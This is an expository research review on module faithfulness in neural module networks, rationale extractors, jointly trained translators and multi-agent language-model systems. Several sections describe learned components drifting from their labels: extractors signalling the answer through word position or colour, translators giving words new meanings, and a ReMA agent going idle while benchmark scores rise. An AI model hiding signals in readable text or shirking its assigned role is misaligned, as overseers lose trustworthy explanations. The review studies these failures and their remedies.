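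Researchers have also begun to use language models that can read images in place of annotated answers. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) has GPT-4o judge whether the visual evidence in a model's reasoning supports its answer, then try to answer the question from that evidence alone. These checks are useful, but they don't test whether a module does what its label says. Suppose a photograph shows several dogs and the question is whether one of them is black. A "find[dogs]" step that returns only the black dog passes both checks, because its output supports the answer and is enough to reach it, but an annotator would mark the other dogs as missing.

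*See2Think* (2026) had two annotators review its judge's scores for 240 reasoning sequences from newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For "render faithfulness", one of three scores given to the steps, the annotators called the judge's verdict reasonable in 70.2% of their ratings and at least partly reasonable in 92.9%. The gap matters if a developer wants to know how often a step fails, because a partly reasonable score may be wrong by enough to change the rate. The annotators were also rating existing scores, and it is easier to accept a score than to arrive at the same one independently. It would be a harder test of the judge if annotators scored the steps themselves before seeing its scores.

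## Why training on final answers pulls modules away from their labels

When training marks only the final answer, it adjusts all the modules together until their combined result is right, and many divisions of the work give the same result. Suppose a network runs module *g* on the input *x* and then module *h* on the output of *g*. For any reversible recoding *T*,

*h*(*T*⁻¹(*T*(*g*(*x*)))) = *h*(*g*(*x*)).

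Suppose the first module outputs *T*(*g*(*x*)) instead of *g*(*x*), and the second module undoes *T* before doing its own job. The network then gives exactly the same answers as the original. For example, "Find[dogs]" could give high probabilities to everything except the dogs if the next module inverted those probabilities. The "Unique" module in CLEVR-Ref+ may be another example.

A recoding like this works only if the later module can learn to undo it, so how far modules drift from their labels depends on the network's design. Subramanian and colleagues traced unfaithful modules to five features of a network and its training, and tested each one's effect on their image network, their text network or both.

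### A flexible module can do its neighbours' work

Every NLVR2 program counts something near the end. Even a question about whether a dog is present becomes a check that the number of dogs is at least one. "Find" and "filter" get their feedback through the "count" module, so the design of "count" affects what they learn. Subramanian and colleagues compared three versions of "count". Each version takes as input the previous module's probability pᵢ for each of the 36 boxes in a photograph.

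*Layer-count* also receives the visual features vᵢ of each box. It computes

count = FF₁(LayerNorm(FF₂(Σ pᵢvᵢ))),

where FF₁ and FF₂ are small trained networks and LayerNorm rescales the numbers between them. If "find" gives every box the same probability, the weighted sum is still a summary of the whole photograph, and the trained layers can estimate the number of objects from it. That would explain the published example in which "count" correctly returns three people from meaningless "find" probabilities. The boxes shown there all have probabilities of about 34%.

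*Sum-count* only adds up the probabilities, Σ pᵢ. It has no weights, so it can't make up for a bad input. With all 36 boxes at 34%, it would return about 12 people, and training could correct the answer only by changing the modules before it. But a simple sum can also overcount. The detector often draws several boxes around one object, so two boxes at 0.9 on the same dog count as 1.8 dogs. Twenty irrelevant boxes at 5% add one more. To reach the right total, "find" may have to divide a dog's probability among its boxes, and if three boxes share a total of 1, they might all fall below the 0.5 threshold for being chosen. This may be why the Sum-count network had the highest precision of all the versions (0.49) and the lowest recall (0.31).

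*Graph-count*, which other researchers designed in 2018, treats the boxes as points in a graph and learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore those with low probabilities. It has fewer than 300 trained parameters and doesn't take the visual features as input.

The network with Layer-count is the least faithful one from the previous section, with 71.2% accuracy and an F1 of 0.11. Accuracy was 68.4% with Sum-count and 69.6% with Graph-count, and F1 was 0.28 with both. Only the counting module differed, so this is good evidence that Layer-count's flexibility made the other modules less faithful. The size of the effect is less certain, because Graph-count's lead over Layer-count ranged from 0.04 to 0.17 across the four scoring schemes that Subramanian and colleagues tried.

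Berlot-Attwell describes a network that goes further, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which uses fixed code for most operations and learns little more than how to recognise attributes such as colour. After 100 example images of a new colour, it answered 93.9% of test questions correctly, 4.6 and 6.1 percentage points more than two module networks. Removing flexibility therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, at least on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. But the network can't learn new operations, so someone has to write them. Training also had to start with easy questions. Otherwise, it either failed to converge or produced a network no better than guessing.

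Berlot-Attwell credits this design with perfect traceability, which is right for the fixed operations. But the network still learns to recognize "red" from final answers, so it could instead learn to detect something that often appears with red.

### Words can carry the whole sentence

Even when the counting module has no weights, "find" can still do the filtering meant for "filter". If "find[dogs]" returns only the black dogs, the sum is the same as if it had returned all the dogs and "filter" had kept only the black ones.

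"Find" can do this only if its input indicates that the sentence is about black dogs, and the network's word vectors can carry that information. LXMERT, the model underneath the image network, processes the whole sentence at once, so its vector for "car" in "red car" can include the information that the car is red. A "find[car]" module that receives this vector may learn to select only red cars, which leaves no other cars for "filter[red]" to remove.

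Subramanian and colleagues give the example "the llamas in both images are eating". In the program for this sentence, the "find" module should select the llamas, but it selects none of them, presumably because it is detecting only llamas that are eating, and none are.

To fix this, they masked every word except those the module is supposed to use and had LXMERT compute the representation from the rest. With masking, "find" selected the llamas correctly. Across the test examples, masking raised the F1 of the Graph-count network from 0.28 to 0.33 and lowered its accuracy from 69.6% to 67.3%.

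The detailed results fit this explanation. A module that detects only red cars will miss cars of other colors, so masking should mainly improve recall. Recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51, while precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29. Most of the improvement was in "find", whose F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.38. "Filter" and "with-relation" hardly changed, and "relocate" got worse. The loss of accuracy isn't surprising either, since the rest of a sentence often helps determine what a word means. For example, a module can find a "bat" more easily if its input also mentions baseball.

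Leaks of this kind come from a design that lets modules apply what they learn about one word to another. In the 2015 network by Andreas and colleagues, each word had its own module with its own weights, and these modules received nothing from the rest of the question. But, as Berlot-Attwell points out, such a network can't use what it has learned about dogs to find wolves. Later networks can, because they share one "find" module among all words and give it a vector that represents the word. However, that vector may also contain information from the rest of the question.

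### No feedback on intermediate outputs

The most direct remedy is to train the modules on the correct outputs. Annotating all of NLVR2 would be expensive, so Subramanian and colleagues used a different dataset, GQA, whose photographs already had marked objects. They took questions such as "Are there any red cars?", which need only "find" and "filter". They counted a detector box as correct if its overlap ratio with a marked object was above 0.75 and as wrong if the ratio was below 0.25, and they ignored the boxes in between. They trained the network on the answers and box labels together, then trained it on NLVR2 with answers alone.

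| Image network | Accuracy | Overall F1 | "Find" F1 | "Filter" F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph-count, masking | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph-count, pre-training | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Graph-count, masking and pre-training | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

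Pre-training alone raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without changing accuracy. Masking alone raised F1 by 0.05, but combining the two raised it by 0.19, more than the sum of their separate gains. One possible reason is that pre-training teaches "find" the right operation, and masking then removes the information it would need to do more than that operation during training on NLVR2. The combination also reduced accuracy less than masking alone did.

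"With-relation" also improved, from 0.37 to 0.47 with both remedies, although pre-training did not cover it. It works on the boxes that other modules select, so better inputs may explain the improvement.

On DROP, Subramanian and colleagues guessed which numbers and dates in the passage the modules "find-num" and "find-date" should return, using rules from *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, the 2020 paper that introduced most of their text modules. Training on these guesses lowered the text network's faithfulness error from 11.2 to 6.5. The answer score, an F1 out of 100, rose slightly from 65.3 to 65.7.

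The rules give no feedback on "find" or "filter", but errors also fell from 13.7 to 7.6 for "find" and from 16.9 to 10.7 for "filter". "Find-num" uses the phrases that "find" selects, so it is unlikely to return the right number unless "find" selects the right event. A little feedback on a program's intermediate steps can therefore improve several modules, even when it comes from imperfect rules.

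### A module that answers directly

Some DROP questions don't fit any program built from the available modules. To cover these, Subramanian and colleagues added "extract-answer", which reads the passage and returns an answer in a single step. It was available for every question, including those the other modules could have handled.

Whenever the system uses a bypass like this, the other modules don't run, so they learn nothing from that question. The network that represents the passage also learns to do the reasoning internally, where no module's output shows it.

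| Text network | Answer F1 | Overall error | "Find" error | "Filter" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program examples, with "extract-answer" | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| No program examples, without "extract-answer" | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Program examples | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 |
| Program examples, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 |
| Program examples and feedback on module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 |

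Without the bypass, the overall error fell from 9.5 to 6.9, but the answer score also fell, from 63.5 to 60.8. Some of the drop in error probably comes from practice. A module that rarely runs may score badly because it hasn't learned its operation well, even if it hasn't learned a different one.

The table also shows that correct programs aren't enough to make modules do what their labels say. The network with the highest error, 11.2, had learned from 4,000 questions paired with programs. These examples taught it which modules to run but didn't specify what each module should return.

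The 2015 network by Andreas and colleagues also had a bypass. According to Berlot-Attwell, it combined the module network's answer with the answer of a second network that received only the question, and often gave plausible answers unrelated to the picture. A later version dropped the second network, learned to write its own programs, and scored higher.

### A missing module

If a program has no module for a step, another module has to perform it. For a question about the longest touchdown, the text network should run find-max-num(find[touchdown]), in which "find" returns every touchdown and "find-max-num" picks the largest number. Without "find-max-num", only find[touchdown] remains, and the network can answer correctly only if "find" selects just the longest touchdown.

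Subramanian and colleagues tested this by removing the modules for sorting and comparison. They report that faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4". This error is worse than the 6.5 of the network with feedback on module outputs, but better than the 11.2 of the network without that feedback. In one published example from the reduced network, the "find" module misses a two-yard touchdown.

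The 8.4 is weak evidence either way because the right comparison depends on whether the network without sorting modules also had feedback on its outputs, which Subramanian and colleagues do not state. Their wording makes sense only if that network had feedback, but their table lists it only for the row with 6.5. If the network had none, removing the sorting modules made the remaining ones more faithful, which is the opposite of the claim.

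Gupta and colleagues provide better evidence that "find" can take over sorting. When the question asked for the longest field goal, their "find" module returned only that one, even though the network had a module for choosing the largest number. Providing the right module therefore doesn't ensure that the network will use it as intended.

### What the remedies cost

The most faithful image network was 2.5 points less accurate than the least faithful one. If accuracy was measured on all 5,772 development sentences for which Subramanian and colleagues had programs, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.2 points either way. The 2.5-point gap is therefore probably real, but smaller gaps, such as the one of about one point between Sum-count and Graph-count, may not be. This margin doesn't include variation between training runs.

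The drop in performance seems to come from restricting the network. Replacing Layer-count with Graph-count lowered performance by 1.6 points, masking lowered it by 2.3, and removing "extract-answer" lowered answer F1 by 2.7 points. Feedback on module outputs did not lower performance on either dataset. Berlot-Attwell similarly writes that developers can either restrict the modules, which limits what the system can later learn, or supervise their outputs, which requires annotations.

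Feedback and masking may be enough without restricting the counting module, but Subramanian and colleagues tried both only with Graph-count. If Layer-count with masking and pre-training were also faithful, developers could keep more of the accuracy. But the model is trained on NLVR2 answers after pre-training, and a flexible counter might let "find" drift from its label again during this later training.

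### Do faithful modules handle new combinations better?

A main argument for modular systems is that they should be able to answer new questions by rearranging familiar steps. This should work better if each module performs only its own step. Subramanian and colleagues tested this idea on both datasets, and the results differed.

They split the NLVR2 data in three different ways. In the first split, training programs had at most seven modules and test programs had more. In the second, training programs used "filter" at most once and test programs at least twice. In the third, no training program contained both "filter" and "with-relation", while every test program did. They compared the networks with Layer-count, with Sum-count, and with Graph-count plus both remedies. More faithful networks did not generalise better.

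On DROP, the training questions asked for maximums and "greater than" comparisons, while the test questions asked for minimums and "less than" comparisons. With the correct programs, the answer score was 32.3 without feedback on module outputs and 78.3 with it.

The two tests require different things of the modules. If a text network trains only on questions about maximums, its "find" module can learn to return just the largest number. When a test question then asks for the minimum, the module that should choose the smallest number never receives it. Feedback prevents this by teaching the earlier modules to return every relevant number. The NLVR2 tests used familiar steps in new numbers or combinations. A network that judges the photographs more or less as a whole, as Layer-count allows, may handle longer sentences about as well as short ones.

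The DROP result doesn't prove that faithfulness caused the improvement. The network with feedback also had more information about where the relevant numbers were, which might have helped even if its modules had remained unfaithful. But the improvement is very large, given that the same kind of feedback raised the network's answer score on ordinary DROP questions by only 0.4. This suggests that a fault in the modules can go unnoticed on an ordinary test set but show up on a new kind of question.

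It is also hard to tell why the module network in Berlot-Attwell's example failed on new combinations. Its modules passed large grids of numbers to one another, while those in the more successful design passed a single short list. The researchers had expected smaller messages to help. But Berlot-Attwell notes that the modules in the better design also shared weights and had direct access to the image, so message size may not be the reason it did better.

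### Networks with a known division of labour

NLVR2 and DROP are too complicated to show whether drift is a general result of training on answers. For simpler tasks, researchers can build the correct division of labour into the data. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, did this with data made from a fixed number of rules. In the simplest version, each example has two random inputs and a rule number *c*, and the correct output is

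y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

Each rule has its own α and β. A network with as many modules as rules could assign one module to each rule.

The experiments compared four designs, all of which receive the rule number. The first is a single network with no modules. In the "Modular" design, each module produces an output and a score for how much that output should count, and the network learns both from the final answer. "Modular-op" is the same, except that the scores can depend only on the rule number. "GT-Modular" has the correct assignment of modules to rules built in. Given enough capacity, the other three designs can compute any function that GT-Modular can.

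Mittal and colleagues measured two kinds of failure. *Collapse* means that some modules go unused. Poor *specialisation* means that modules don't keep to separate rules. With *R* rules that are equally common, two of their measures are

worst collapse = 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module),

inverse mutual information = 1 − I(module; rule) / log R.

*I* is the mutual information, or how much knowing the rule reduces uncertainty about which module is active. Both measures are 0 for a perfect division. Suppose that, with four rules and four modules, one module handles two rules and another never runs. Worst collapse is 1 because one module is idle, but inverse mutual information is only 0.25 because each rule still has a definite module. If all four modules contribute equally to every rule, worst collapse is 0 and inverse mutual information is 1.

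Two further metrics cover specialisation. *Alignment* compares the record of which module handled which rule with the closest one-to-one assignment. *Adaptation* measures whether module use shifts to match when some rules become more common than others.

Across about 20,000 networks trained on 2 to 32 rules, GT-Modular did best in most comparisons. Modular usually beat the single network, though often only slightly. Modular and Modular-op both showed collapse and poor specialisation, and these problems grew with the number of rules, which is also when a correct division would have helped most. With only a few rules, the single network often did as well or better.

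These results suggest that better accuracy doesn't fully explain why networks drift. On NLVR2, the least faithful module network was the most accurate, so drifting could improve the answers. In the tests by Mittal and colleagues, the correct division gave better answers and the networks could represent it, but training still didn't produce it.

The comparison with neural module networks has a limit, though. In those networks, the program decides which module runs, so they already have the kind of assignment that only GT-Modular has. Their problem arises because several modules run in a chain and training checks only the final output. In the simplest of Mittal and colleagues' tasks, a module's output goes almost directly into the answer, so the correct answer shows quite precisely what the module should have returned.

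*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (2023) makes the same distinction in a mathematical analysis of how simple linear modules learn. A modular design guarantees that modules can be combined, but not that they will specialise.

### Scarce resources and specialisation

A possible remedy is to leave a network too little capacity to do the work in any way other than the one its labels describe. Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, using a two-module network and a task with two handwritten digits. The correct answer is one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module can do its share by recognising one digit and signalling to the other module only whether that digit is odd or even.

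They varied *p*, the proportion of possible connections between the modules that the network has. A standard measure of how separate the modules are is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0, when every neuron in one module connects to every neuron in the other, to 0.5, when the modules are cut off from each other. They measured specialisation in three ways:

- *Probing:* they froze the network and trained a separate reader to identify each digit from one module's activity.
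- *Ablation:* they trained a reader on both modules, then silenced one and recorded how much worse the reader became at each digit.
- *Correlation:* they kept one digit the same, changed the other, and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

All three gave similar results. The modules specialised only weakly, even when each saw only its own digit and Q was above 0.4. Specialisation rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. With 25 neurons per module, a Q of 0.4 still leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, which is more than enough for a task that needs one yes-or-no fact.

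Small modules and few connections encouraged specialisation. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules began to specialise once neither was large enough to recognise both digits. They specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one then revealed a lot about the other. Similarly, if nearly all the fire engines in a set of training photographs are red, training on answers alone does little to make a network separate "find[fire engine]" from "filter[red]".

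A narrow layer of five neurons between the modules and the final output also increased specialisation. Béna and Goodman suggest that it limits what the output stage can compute, so the modules have to do most of the computation. The explanation for the better "find" modules under Sum-count and Graph-count is very similar, although it concerns a quite different kind of network.

Their findings also show two ways in which a measure of specialisation can mislead. First, when each module had its own output and the more confident one was used as the answer, one module often ended up determining every answer while the other supplied information. The measures scored this division of labour as weak specialisation because they detected only a split by digit. Second, specialisation changed over time. It dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange information over many connections, so a description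 that fits a module before the exchange may not fit it afterwards.

These networks are tiny, and the measures show which digit a module has information about, not which operation it performs. So the results are better evidence about the conditions that favour specialisation than about how often a module in a large system matches its label.

Restricting the final step in a similar way has also helped with prompted language models. In *Breaking the Chain*, decisions followed edited rubrics and similar structures much more often when an external tool computed the decision instead of the model. Like Sum-count, the tool can't compute an answer directly from the original input. But part of the improvement may come from the tool's more reliable arithmetic, and *Breaking the Chain* cautions that using a tool doesn't show whether the model has learned to rely on the structure.

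## Modules trained together that exchange readable text

Training can change what a grid of numbers means without anyone noticing, and it can do the same to words. If modules pass each other words, a person can read every step, but the modules may still drift from their labels. When training scores only the final answer, it doesn't require the words to keep their usual meanings, so the modules can come to use them in ways no reader would guess.

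### An extractor that signals the answer

Some text classifiers consist of two modules. An *extractor* reads the whole text and picks out a few words, and a *predictor* sees only those words and chooses a category. In the version that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016, both modules train together, without labels showing which words the extractor should pick. Training rewards choosing the correct category and selecting a few, mostly consecutive words. The selected words look like a trustworthy explanation of the predictor's choice because it sees no others.

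*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of how joint training can fail. Suppose the extractor picks only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. Given the invented review "The beer looks flat and tastes worse", it passes on "The". The predictor also receives the word's position, so it can answer "negative" whatever the word means. Neither module's label is accurate, because the extractor has already classified the review.

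The selection in this example is very short and is enough to predict the category, so a test of those two properties would pass it. Yu and colleagues therefore add a condition on the words that the extractor leaves behind:

H(Y | leftover words) ≥ H(Y | selected words) + h.

H(Y | …) is the uncertainty about the category Y that remains after seeing those words, and h is a margin the developer chooses. The toy extractor fails because it leaves nearly all the evidence unextracted.

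To check real extractors, they trained a separate predictor on the words the extractors did not pick. The texts were short reviews of how a beer looked, split evenly between the two categories, and the extractors picked about eight words from each review. A classifier that read the full text was right 87.1% of the time.

| Extractor | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
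| Picks words at random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Classifies the review first, then picks words | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for useful leftover words | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The extractor that classifies first has the best accuracy, almost matching that of the full text, but it leaves almost all the evidence in the words it doesn't select. This doesn't prove that it uses a code. Reviews repeat themselves, so even a random selection leaves plenty of evidence, and an extractor that has already classified the review could pick one ordinary word that supports the answer. A more telling test used longer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about appearance. When the extractors picked 10% of the words, the one that classified first was five points more accurate than the 2016 design, but only 68% of its selections fell in the marked sentences, compared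 with 86% for the 2016 design.

The penalty in the last row comes from a third module, which predicts the category from the leftover words during training. The extractor receives more reward when this module fails. On the longer reviews, the penalty raised the share of selections in the marked sentences back to 86% and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Yu and colleagues also found what looks like a code in the 2016 design. When they penalised selections of more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words, the extractor mostly picked colour words. Most of these reviews start with the beer's colour, so the extractor could use some colours to signal "positive" and others "negative". Accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for the full text, which suggests the code worked less well on new reviews. A reader who saw "dark-brown/black color" highlighted in a review of a beer's appearance would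 probably think it a reasonable explanation. But colour may also be weak evidence of quality. Swapping one colour for another in the same review would help show how much the predictor relied on colour.

### The purpose people read into a module

An extractor can mislead people even when the words it selects keep their ordinary meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give an invented film review as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The extractor has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it has also learned to select the kind of words that people highlight. It therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative".

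This explanation is faithful by the usual standard, since "disappointed" was the predictor's only input. But changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the answer, so someone relying on the explanation to dispute the decision would argue about the wrong word.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to a habit that psychologists have studied since the 1940s, when people in an experiment described moving shapes as if they had emotions and intentions. People also assume that words were highlighted for a purpose. Some will think the system chose the words as a summary and then decided without using the rest, while others will think it decided first and then chose them as supporting evidence. Training on final answers does not guarantee that either interpretation is correct.

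They explain the results of Subramanian and colleagues in the same way. A program correctly records which modules ran, so it is an accurate chain of causes. But people expect the modules to behave as their names suggest, and training never enforced that behaviour. On this account, an explanation needs both an accurate chain and modules that behave as its presentation leads people to expect.

Developers can correct a module's label instead of the module. In Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative, the predictor first decides from the full text. The extractor then picks words, and the system checks that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone. This check justifies labeling the words "supporting evidence". It doesn't show that the words caused the original decision, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the words include everything the predictor used.

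They also tested whether selections carry information apart from the words themselves, by having a separate network predict a system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews from IMDB, where guessing would be right half the time, the network was right 69.1% of the time for the 2016 design and 54.2% of the time for FRESH, a 2020 system that trains the extractor first and the predictor afterwards. Its accuracy was lower for FRESH on four of the five datasets with results for both systems, but it was above chance on all six datasets where they tested FRESH.

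This doesn't show that either predictor relies on position, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. Positive reviewers might tend to put their verdict last. Even separate training doesn't rule out a hidden decision, because an extractor that learns from the final categories can still favour one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that only an extractor with no access to the final task could count as a true summariser, and that no existing system met this condition.

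### Translation through a middle language

Translation allows a more direct test, because researchers can compare both the intermediate and the final text with human translations. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected a French-to-English translator to an English-to-German one. They first trained each translator on human translations of talks, then trained the two together on picture captions. During this joint training, they rewarded the first translator when its English made the correct German more probable, whether or not the English was good.

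The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how many word sequences a translation shares with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The language model in the last two rows was trained on picture captions.

| Training on captions | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second translator only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, rewarded for German | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, also rewarded for matching the picture | 14.2 | 26.2 |
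| Both, also rewarded for probable English | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Both, with both extra rewards | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Joint training raised the German score by eight points while the English score fell by more than half. This deterioration of the English is called *language drift*. In one example, the French describes an old man in a black jacket looking at the table. The English begins "a old teaching black watching on the table" and repeats "table" several times. The German still describes an older man in black looking at the table, although his jacket has become a shirt.

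Some words also acquired new meanings. In 35 captions where the human English had "child", the first translator in one pair wrote "punk" 15 times, and in the examples that Lee and colleagues show, the second translator correctly turned it into the German for "child". No training text used "punk" for a child. Someone reading only the English would blame the first translator for an error that doesn't harm the German, and a new second translator would translate "punk" literally.

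The first of the two extra rewards is a language model's score for how probable the English is, and it mainly restores grammar. With this reward, on a separate set of talks, the share of the human translators' "to"s that the system reproduced rose from 22% to 55%, but the share of nouns rose only from 38% to 39%, and the share of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The intermediate text can therefore become fluent without conveying the original content much better. The second reward comes from a model that matches captions to pictures. With both rewards, the share of adjectives rose to 33% and that of nouns to 43%, and Lee and colleagues no longer found swaps like "punk".

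Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the experiment with a different training technique and got the same result. The German score rose from 15.7 to 27.1, and the English score fell from 29.4 to 14.5. Their remedy needs neither pictures nor a language model:

1. Copy both translators and train the copies together for a good German score.
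2. Have the copied French-to-English translator write English captions.
3. Briefly train the original French-to-English translator to imitate those captions.
4. Train the original English-to-German translator to work with the new English, and start again.

The imitation phase is short (200 steps, after 4,000 of joint training) so that the original picks up regular patterns in the captions but few of their oddities. The German score reached 28.3 and the English score stayed at 29.4. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score soon dropped sharply while the German score kept improving, so joint training was still causing drift.

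A simpler remedy, continuing to train on human translations during joint training, did nearly as well, scoring 27.4 for German and 29.7 for English. With five times as much weight on the human translations, English rose to 30.8 but German fell to 24.6. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later reported in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that training with this remedy can collapse at a late stage, while the copying method leaves a model that assigns lower probability to human-written text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

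A steady English score shows only that the English is no worse than before by that measure, and it can still be poor. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the copying method produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". Lu and colleagues also had an image-matching model pick the right picture out of 20 from the English alone. It succeeded 21.9% of the time before joint training, 21.7% after joint training with the copying method, and 9.7% after ordinary joint training. The copying method kept the meaning from getting worse, but the meaning was already unreliable before joint training.

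### Language-model agents that stop contributing

In translation, both modules have to do something because neither can turn French into German alone. When the modules are two general language models, either may be able to solve the whole problem, so the other may contribute little. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar risk in groups of simpler agents, called the *lazy agent* problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, training can discourage another from exploring, because its exploration might hurt the first agent's performance.

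In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, a system that solves mathematics problems through a dialogue between two agents. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors progress, and a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps. Both are the same language model with different prompts, and training rewards only the final answer.

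In one published dialogue, the problem is to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent, which is labelled as the planner, does the whole calculation. It notices that L appears twice but misses the second E, so it gets 7!/2! = 2,520 instead of the correct 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The reasoning agent sends a blank reply. The meta-thinking agent then declares the problem finished, and the reasoning agent just copies 2,520 as the answer.

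Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and recording how much the model's word-by-word predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew.

The final scores would not have revealed this. These are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks for the version with about seven billion parameters:

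| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two agents, prompted but not trained | 50.2 |
| Two agents, ordinary joint training (ReMA) | 52.0 |
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1 |
| Two agents, trained with Zhang and colleagues' remedy | 58.4 |

Training improved ReMA's average benchmark score even as one agent stopped contributing. The MATH500 score fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Zhang and colleagues connect this drop to the agent's laziness, but it is only three problems out of 500. Prompts that told the agents to stick to their roles and avoid empty replies raised the score to 75.6 and restored part of the reasoning agent's influence.

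Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the credit for each dialogue by its number of turns. Each turn in a correct two-turn dialogue therefore gets twice as much credit as each turn in a correct four-turn dialogue. Dialogues with blank or trivial replies tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula reinforced them more strongly. Zhang and colleagues claim that the same bias favours short dialogues when the answer is wrong, but the opposite seems true, since dividing by fewer turns makes each turn's penalty larger. Their explanation is therefore strongest for problems that the system already solves.

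Their remedy removes the division and adds a reward for influence. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. With these changes, both agents' influence grew during training, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because training now rewarded something very close to what the researchers measured.

An agent can also influence the dialogue without doing the job its label describes. For example, a reasoning agent that confidently makes a mistake can change everything that follows. If it instead checks a calculation that was already correct, it is doing its job, but the dialogue may end the same way without it. The blocking test is good at finding an agent that does nothing, but someone still has to read the messages to see whether an active agent is planning or calculating.

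Later work treats the problem as general. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists lazy agents among five recurring failures in trained groups of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains each agent on the difference it makes to the group's reward, instead of giving every agent the same reward. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), nine agents learned faster from this kind of signal than from a shared reward. However, the agents did not interact, so the result is weak evidence about a planner and a reasoner in conversation.

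The measured difference also depends on how the experimenter removes an agent. *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports that deleting agents gives most of the credit to those the structure depends on, such as the one that coordinates the others. A language model's judgments of what each agent contributed did not reproduce the deletion results. In the "ELLIPSE" dialogue, deleting the reasoning agent would leave the system without a final answer, so that agent would look indispensable even if it only copied a number.

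### Freezing modules and training them separately

Freezing the first translator is the surest way to stop its English from drifting, but it lowers the German score. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the score was 2.1 points lower than with unrestricted joint training and 5.5 points lower than with both extra rewards. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, it was 5.1 points lower than with unrestricted training and 6.3 points lower than with the copying method. The frozen translator had learned from talks and could not adapt to captions. Freezing also preserves the errors a translator makes before joint training. At that stage, Lu and colleagues' version turned the man climbing a rock wall into "a man named after a rock man".

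Freezing one module also does not ensure that the next one's label stays accurate. The second translator trains on the frozen first translator's English, including its mistakes, and can learn to translate a particular mistake into the right German. Its improvement may come partly from learning about captions and partly from learning to correct the first translator's mistakes. Testing it on English captions written by people would show how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary English.

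Separate training, as in FRESH, prevents the extractor and predictor from developing a code together, since the predictor doesn't exist yet when the extractor is trained. Jacovi and Goldberg report that FRESH's error rate was between 0% and 90% higher than that of similar classifiers that read the full text, depending on the dataset. An increase of 90% would turn an error rate of 10% into 19%. Much of the increase may come from hiding most of the text from the predictor, because the jointly trained 2016 design also made more errors than full-text classifiers and did worse than FRESH on several datasets. A module trained separately can also have the wrong label. Saha and colleagues' paraphrase module, for example, was trained this way and still shortened most of its sentences.

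ReMA's two agents share their weights, so each would need its own copy of the model before one could be frozen. A frozen reasoning agent could no longer learn to reply with blanks, but the meta-thinking agent could still learn to write complete solutions, leaving the reasoning agent only to copy the answer.

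## Language-model agents named after roles

Many developers now build systems in which, as in ReMA, every agent is the same language model with a different prompt, but they don't train the agents together. They tell one copy that it is the "planner", another that it is the "reviewer", and a third that it is the "chair", who turns the others' reports into a decision. These labels are only instructions, which the model may follow fully, partly or not at all.

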